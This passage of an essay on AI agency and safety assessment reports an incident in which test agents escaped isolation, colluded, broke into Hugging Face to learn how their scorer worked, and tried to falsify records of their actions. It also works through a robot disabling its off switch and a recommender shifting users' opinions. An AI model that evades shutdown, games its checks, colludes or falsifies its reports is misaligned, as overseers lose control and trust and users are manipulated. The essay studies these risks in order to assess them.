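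Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained each agent on a record of 500 to 10,000 random moves, with ten agents for each length. They then queried each agent with goals of various depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

| Greatest goal depth in the questions | Average error, agents trained on 500 steps | Average error, agents trained on 10,000 steps |
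|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

If an action has five possible outcomes, their average probability is 0.2, so an error of 0.155 is large and an error of 0.031 is fairly small. Training made much more difference than lengthening the questions did. This makes sense because longer questions can only give a more precise picture of what the agent has learned, including its mistakes.

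Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The procedure still worked well for agents whose average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, since real systems will probably also fail at some goals.

However, each agent in this experiment had an explicit model, which it built from its record of random moves and used to plan, although the recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of a system known to have one. It doesn't test whether systems without an explicit model, such as the Atari player, end up with an implicit one.

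### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly random policies and to environments that the system can't fully observe.

Random policies need a stricter limit on failure. Suppose the robot at the door tosses a fair coin to decide whether to beep or flash. Its chance of success is half the chance of one outcome plus half the chance of the other, which is always 0.5. The best possible chance is never more than 1, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never more than 0.5, yet we can learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The guarantee is also looser for random policies. With ten tries at the door and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 for a deterministic policy and 0.34 for a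 random one.

The extension to hidden states seems too strong to be true, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the robot and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the robot only has to choose correctly between beeping and flashing. It can then move at random and still do as well as possible on these goals, because sooner or later it will happen to push the door ten times. It could even achieve the goal without any sign that it had done so.

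This result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the goals refer to the real states, not to the robot's observations. If they referred only to observations, and every observation were the same, a perfect policy wouldn't need to reflect the door. Second, the robot has unlimited time. If it were penalized for taking too long, wandering would no longer be the best policy, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false.

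Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler. "At most seven successes in ten tries" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures, and a competent policy has to handle all of them. He instead offers a choice between only two sequences, such as several successes in a row or one failure. For the door, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, four have a probability of 0.240, and a single failure has a probability of 0.3. An ideal policy would therefore bet on three successes over one failure, but on one failure over four successes. These two choices place the true probability between 0.68 and 0.72, which is a more precise estimate than the switching point in ten tries gives.

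### A model that nobody consults

To get from this theorem to a conclusion about agency, one might argue as follows:

1. A system that is competent at enough goals has a world model.
2. A system that has a world model and pursues goals acts on its representation of what its actions will bring about.
3. So a system that is competent at enough goals acts on such a representation.

The word "has" means different things in the two premises. The theorem shows that an observer can recover a model from the policy, while the second premise requires the system itself to represent the model and use it. For example, an astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a few years of high tides in a tide table, but the table contains no entry for the moon, and a harbour master can use it without knowing that the moon affects tides.

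The same is true of a lookup table for the robot at the door, like the stored conversations Block described. Its entries are "flash" for k up to 6 and "beep" from 7 onwards. We can recover 0.7 from them, and if the table covered enough goals, we could recover the whole environment. So a lookup table has a world model in the theorem's sense. Richens and colleagues accept the general point, writing that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses it to plan.

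The theorem still helps explain where competence comes from. The table's information about the environment must have had a source, and if training produced the policy, that source was training. This counts against a simple reading of Brooks, on which a system could become good at many long tasks without acquiring such information. The theorem doesn't show that the system stores the information separately from its habits, as the second can-collecting robot does.

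Shea's *Representation and Agency* suggests also looking for mechanisms that keep a system's representations coherent, which Shea argues agents characteristically have. Accounts like Dennett's build coherence into the idea of an agent, because we can't predict a system by its beliefs and desires if its actions constantly work against one another. Shea argues that anyone who thinks of representations as real states inside a system has to add coherence as a further requirement. A policy that is competent at the door goals has to make coherent bets, but the table's bets are coherent only because its author filled it in carefully. If someone changed one entry, nothing would adjust the others to match. In the robot that plans from a model, correcting one probability would change every decision that depends on it.

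A researcher could test for this by editing the model and watching the system's choices, much as Turner and colleagues did with the mouse in the maze. Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because a system that responds sensibly to interventions must already have a causal model. That objection is fair if the researcher assumes the system will respond sensibly, but it has less force if the researcher makes the edit and observes how the system responds.

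### Whether real systems are competent enough

The first premise also requires that the system can take this kind of goal as input, which real systems may not be able to do. The robot arm's goal input is a position for the block, so there is no way to give it a choice between succeeding at most six times in ten and succeeding more than six. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the arm, even if it is excellent at reaching positions. A language model can receive such a goal in words, but it might answer badly because it is poor at probability, not because it lacks information about the door.

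Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic system can be expected to be competent at every goal. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect deterministic policy that considers only its present state and goal will do worse than that rate on some goal. Small shortfalls accumulate over repeated steps. For example, a policy that does 99% as well as possible on one step does only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as well as possible on a goal that requires a hundred independent repetitions of that step. The proof doesn't cover policies with memory, but there is no obvious reason why memory alone would stop small errors from accumulating.

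This problem is less serious than it sounds. The original proof needs competence only at a small set of goals for each transition. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for systems that perform well on average over a range of tasks. Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time and certify those where a policy's bets agree with the true probability.

One experiment used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The system reliably fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route, but it often got stuck going in circles when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper. A system can evidently have an accurate model of one part of its world and a useless model of another. But the method has two limits. The tester must already know the true probabilities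 or have good estimates of them, and the systems tested, like those of Richens and colleagues, planned with explicit models.

Lu and colleagues also show that without such a check, an observer can mistake bad planning for a false picture of the world. If a policy does badly in the real environment, one can construct an imaginary environment in which it does well. An observer who assumes that the system is competent will recover this imaginary environment and take it to be the system's picture of the world. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in inferring preferences.

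Also, not every system receives a statement of its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems show how to recover the model by comparing a policy's responses to different tasks. If a system has to work out its situation from its own experience, any information about the world has to be in its memory instead.

### Old ice and new ice

Even a policy that meets every condition has a model only of the environment in which it is competent. If the frozen mouse could handle enough complicated goals, we could work out from its choices how slippery the ice was during training. If the ice later changed, the mouse would keep making the same choices.

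Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that a system able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a robot's button turns on a lamp and a fan together. To achieve any goal involving them, the robot only needs to know that both come on. Whether the fan draws its power through the lamp matters only when someone unplugs the lamp.

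Success with many goals therefore can't replace the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. A language model that writes "pots" so that the user will see "stop" has an ability that the door questions can't test.

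## What the answer changes in a safety assessment

### From agency to risk

People who assess the safety of AI systems care about agency mainly because of one argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out at length in a 2021 report. A simplified version goes like this:

1. The system has a goal that it keeps pursuing over time and in different situations.
2. For most goals of this kind, having more resources and not being shut down make success more likely.
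3. The system tends to do things that make its goal easier to achieve later.
4. So the system will tend to gain resources and avoid being shut down.

The can-collecting robot could learn to disable its off switch without any instinct for survival. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it reaches the three cans in the next room. Going there has an expected return of 0.7 × 2.43 = 1.70, which is less than the return of 2 from picking up the two cans at its wheels. If the robot first spends one step disabling the switch, it collects the three cans one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 2.43 = 2.19, the highest of the three options. With a γ of 0.5, disabling the switch first has a return of only 0.38, so the robot should pick up the two nearby cans instead.

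The premises require different kinds of agency. The first requires only that the system have a goal that predicts its behavior for as long as the goal lasts. The robot arm has little to gain from extra resources, because its task ends once the block is in place.

The second premise is about what is useful for achieving goals, so it doesn't depend on there being an agent. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes it from the claim that highly intelligent agents will pursue what is useful. For example, money would help most people get what they want, but it doesn't follow that most people will rob a bank.

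The third premise applies only to a system whose choices depend on what its actions make possible. Reinforcement learning can produce this dependence in a policy that never looks ahead, but such a policy would disable its off switch only if similar behavior had led to reward in training. A robot that plans from a model could disable the switch as soon as it found out what the switch was for.

It also matters whether the system adapts when people get in its way. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a person can override, and note that its policy will generally be worse if the system ignores how the overriding works. If someone cancels all of a robot's left turns, a robot that adapts will look for a route with only right turns, while one that can't adapt will keep trying to turn left and is much easier to contain.

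Dung goes through his five dimensions in a similar way. He thinks that seeking power requires some goal-directedness, and that disempowering humanity would probably require long-term planning. Autonomy and efficacy make a system more dangerous because people can stop prompting a system that lacks autonomy, or stop carrying out the suggestions of one that lacks efficacy, but only if they notice that it is working against them. A system without either property might still deceive the people it depends on or find ways to become more independent, and people could also use it to harm others. Dung leaves open whether being able to reflect on reasons makes a system more dangerous, since this could make it less predictable but could also make it less inclined to seek power.

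This argument doesn't depend on several of the requirements that philosophers have proposed for agency. A robot can disable its off switch without having a metabolism to maintain, and a chance duplicate of it with no training history would be just as hard to switch off. So an assessor who concludes that a system isn't an agent because it lacks one of these properties has not shown that it is safe.

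### A recommender that looked safe

Researchers have suggested that recommendation systems nudge people towards extreme views. People with such views are more predictable, so it is easier to find something they will click on. As a remedy, Tom Everitt and others proposed in 2021 that developers reward the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions would come from a model of the user's opinions as they were before she saw the recommendation.

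In a causal diagram of this design, the recommendation affects both the user's later opinions and the predicted clicks, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. The standard analysis of such diagrams implies that the system has no incentive to change her opinions, and Everitt and his co-authors judged the design safe.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later found that this verdict depends on how the developers obtained the model of the user, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose they fitted it to past records in which users who saw an angry article became angrier and clicked on six more articles that week, while users who saw a calm article clicked on four. The model therefore predicts more clicks after an angry article, and the system learns to recommend angry articles. If the angry articles hadn't changed anyone's opinions, the records might have shown only three clicks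 after them, and the system would have learned to recommend calm ones.

The system's policy thus depends on how recommendations change people's opinions, even though its reward never refers to the changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues say we can interpret this as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because the system adapts to how its recommendations affect them. They think the original proposal was probably about another kind of model, such as one that estimates what a user would click on if her opinions stayed the same. But both versions have the same diagram, so the diagram can't show which of them is safe. They conclude that we can trust this kind of analysis only if nothing except the agents' policies adapts to changes elsewhere in the system.

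Testing the finished recommender might not reveal the problem. If its parameters are frozen, it won't respond when people start to react differently to angry articles. Its dependence on their reactions appears only when the developers collect new records and retrain it, so an assessment has to cover the training process and the source of its data.

Kenton and colleagues reasoned from the diagram and didn't run a recommender, so the example doesn't show how far anyone's opinions would move, or that the system represents opinions at all. But for a user whose views become more extreme, it makes little difference whether the system planned to change them or had only learned that angry articles do well.

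### Degrees of agency

A yes-or-no verdict on agency hides many of these differences, and two groups of researchers have proposed scales to replace it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact: how far it affects the world without a person in between.
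- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

A person who uses a search engine to review the literature on a subject has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. A more agentic system could write the review given only the subject. Many factory robots, by contrast, work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agents.

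Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so the same degree of control scores higher in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity is lowest for a single goal that the system can pursue directly, and highest for goals that it has to break into many parts and balance against one another. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do. They rate AlphaGo at 1 for both generality and efficacy, because it can only affect a game of Go. A Waymo self-driving car scores 2 for generality and 4 on the other three dimensions.

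The table applies both schemes to a language model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the levels shown for their scheme, rating ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The entries for the other scheme are extrapolations from its definitions.

| Scheme | Property | Without a tool loop | With a tool loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | chooses how to answer | also chooses what steps to take |
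| | Directness of impact | low, since a person must act on the answer | high, if its tools change things directly |
| | Goal-directedness | some | clearer, if the task has a measurable result |
| | Long-term planning | within one answer | across many steps |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | 2 | 3 |
| | Efficacy | 2 | 3 |
| | Goal complexity | 3 | 4 |
| | Generality | 3 | 3 |

The loop doesn't explain all of the difference between the two columns, because the models differ too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the higher goal complexity to Claude's stronger reasoning. But they also say that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, and they recommend reassessing a system for each deployment. So a developer who finds a model harmless in a chat window can't assume it will be harmless in a product that lets it send emails and edit files.

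The schemes differ on whether to count influence that passes through people. Chan and colleagues' second characteristic includes only effects without a person in between, and Dung likewise gives a plain language model no efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its answers can change what people think and decide. Their choice seems better for a safety assessment, because a chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking their medicine has done harm even though a person carried out the last step.

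A robot with slight control over physical objects and a chatbot with moderate influence on people both score 3 for efficacy, but they need different safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these ratings as rough initial guidance and make more use of the separate dimensions. They suggest periodic review may be enough for a system that automates a single task, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Comparing a system's output with its instructions works for simple goals but becomes less reliable when the goal involves long plans or trade-offs that people find hard to judge.

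A profile of one model can also be too narrow. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* grades systems on how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. It rates a language model fairly low on modelling outcomes, because it credits the model only with correlations between prompts and responses. It argues that a group of such models with tools can nevertheless do things that none of them could do alone, so testing each model separately underestimates the risk. An incident in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support.

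### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

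METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and not to steal the answers. The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Three facts in this record support their judgement:

- Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, so they had little reason to steal them.
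- They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and would fail them if they had cheated.
- The attack grew out of joint projects to fool the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed, and they were confident of this, so an honest solution was no use to them.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included the check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed. The attack makes sense only if we attribute both a goal and a false belief to the agents. Dennett's intentional stance is meant to work this way, and attributing both predicts their behaviour much better than attributing the goal alone.

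But other goals also fit much of the record. METR reports that agents joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is weaker evidence of selflessness than it sounds, because the agents recruited for these experiments often had little to lose, being near the end of their budgets or believing the scorer would fail them anyway. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate whether this training explained the agents' behavior.

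These explanations would lead to different behaviour if someone told the agents that the answers alone were enough.

| Attributed goal | What the agent would probably do next |
|---|---|
| Pass its own task | submit its answer and stop |
| Help the other agents | tell them, then join their next project |
| Follow other agents' requests | carry on until one of them told it to stop |

Nobody could run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Activity against Hugging Face fell when the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, which is close to a natural experiment. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall was a response to the lack of useful results.

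The agents' written reasoning is important evidence, though the reason an agent writes down may not be what caused its action. Many agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions, and in at least 7% of the transcripts they ran small tests of ways to do so. But falsifying their reasoning didn't seem to be a goal, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. That makes the reasoning more credible than if they had written it for an audience.

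There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and warns that the resulting analysis may be too charitable.

The agents also did not all behave alike. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack joined in. But a comment on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes a case in which an agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Attributing a single goal to "the agents" therefore summarizes what most of them did.

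OpenAI's choice of remedy depends on which goal the agents had. If their main goal was to pass their tasks, removing the impossible tasks and making the scoring clear should help a great deal. If they tended to help other agents with almost anything, the same models could cause trouble even in a well-designed test. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover both, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months.

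### Systems that only predict

If agency is a source of danger, one response is to build systems without it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses these theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty. The system would estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. One use would be as a guardrail for an AI agent. The system would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and a program could block the action if that probability was too high.

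The obvious objection is that it takes very little to turn a good predictor into an agent:

1. Write down some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a chosen goal.
3. Carry out the most promising action.
4. Give the predictor the results and repeat.

Suppose the goal is to make a program's tests pass, and the predictor gives a 0.7 probability of success for editing a certain line and 0.2 for reinstalling a library. The loop edits the line. If the tests still fail, the predictor's next estimates reflect that failure, and the loop tries something else. The whole system pursues the goal and adapts to the results of its actions, so it has every property that the argument from agency to risk requires, even though the predictor inside it has no preference about whether the tests pass.

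This objection shows that the safety of the design depends on what people build around the predictor, not that the predictor is itself an agent or that using it as a guardrail is dangerous. The proposal therefore has to include some control over who can use the predictor and for what. That may be difficult, since Chan and colleagues point to strong economic and military incentives to build more agentic systems. Eric Drexler's older proposal to provide advanced AI as a collection of narrow services faces a similar difficulty, because someone could connect the services in a loop.

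A predictor could also acquire an incentive to influence the world without such a loop. Chan and colleagues cite Krueger and others, who showed that a simple predictive algorithm can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how developers train it. If a system predicts what people will read and its predictions determine what they see, it can become more accurate by making people more predictable. The recommender had the same flaw. Developers can reduce this risk by training the predictor only on events that its predictions couldn't have affected. This is possible with old scientific data but harder for a guardrail in daily use, because blocking an action changes what happens next.

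The causal definition is a poor guide to whether such a design has succeeded. It counts even a critic that only estimates rewards as an agent, so it would also count a Scientist AI together with its training process. Safety depends on whether the system adapts only to what is true or also to what its answers will cause.

### Assessing a system without calling it an agent

Some people would conclude that assessors should drop the word "agent" and test what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its dispositions). There is a good case for this, because the word is easily misunderstood. People who agree about how a frozen policy behaves can still disagree about whether it is an agent, and an assessor who reported that it "is not an agent" could lead readers to think that it doesn't pursue anything.

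Regulators also seem able to manage without the word "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, grade AI systems by the risk they pose. The usual scheme for self-driving cars grades them by how much of the driving they do. None of the three requires anyone to decide whether a system is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still think the AI Act and the NIST framework could take more account of the properties that make up agency.

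Some also object that calling software an agent shifts attention away from the people who built it. Chan and colleagues reply that recognising a system's agency needn't excuse anyone. The law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is an agent. They use the word deliberately, to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. The Hugging Face incident supports them, since OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation.

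But tests of capabilities and dispositions can't replace the ideas behind the word "agent". A capability test shows what a system can do when someone asks, and language models often don't use their abilities fully. A disposition test shows what a system does in the situations the assessor thought to try. To predict what it will do in other situations, the assessor needs a hypothesis about what goal the system is pursuing, and a wrong hypothesis can fit every test so far, as it did for the network that seemed to be going for the coin.

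The assessor also has to decide which system to test. A model, the loop around it, a thousand copies that can message one another, and the training process that will produce the next version can all have different dispositions. The assessor can't choose among these from a list of test results, but can get some guidance from the argument from agency to risk, which implies looking for whatever keeps pursuing a goal and finds another way when someone blocks the first one.
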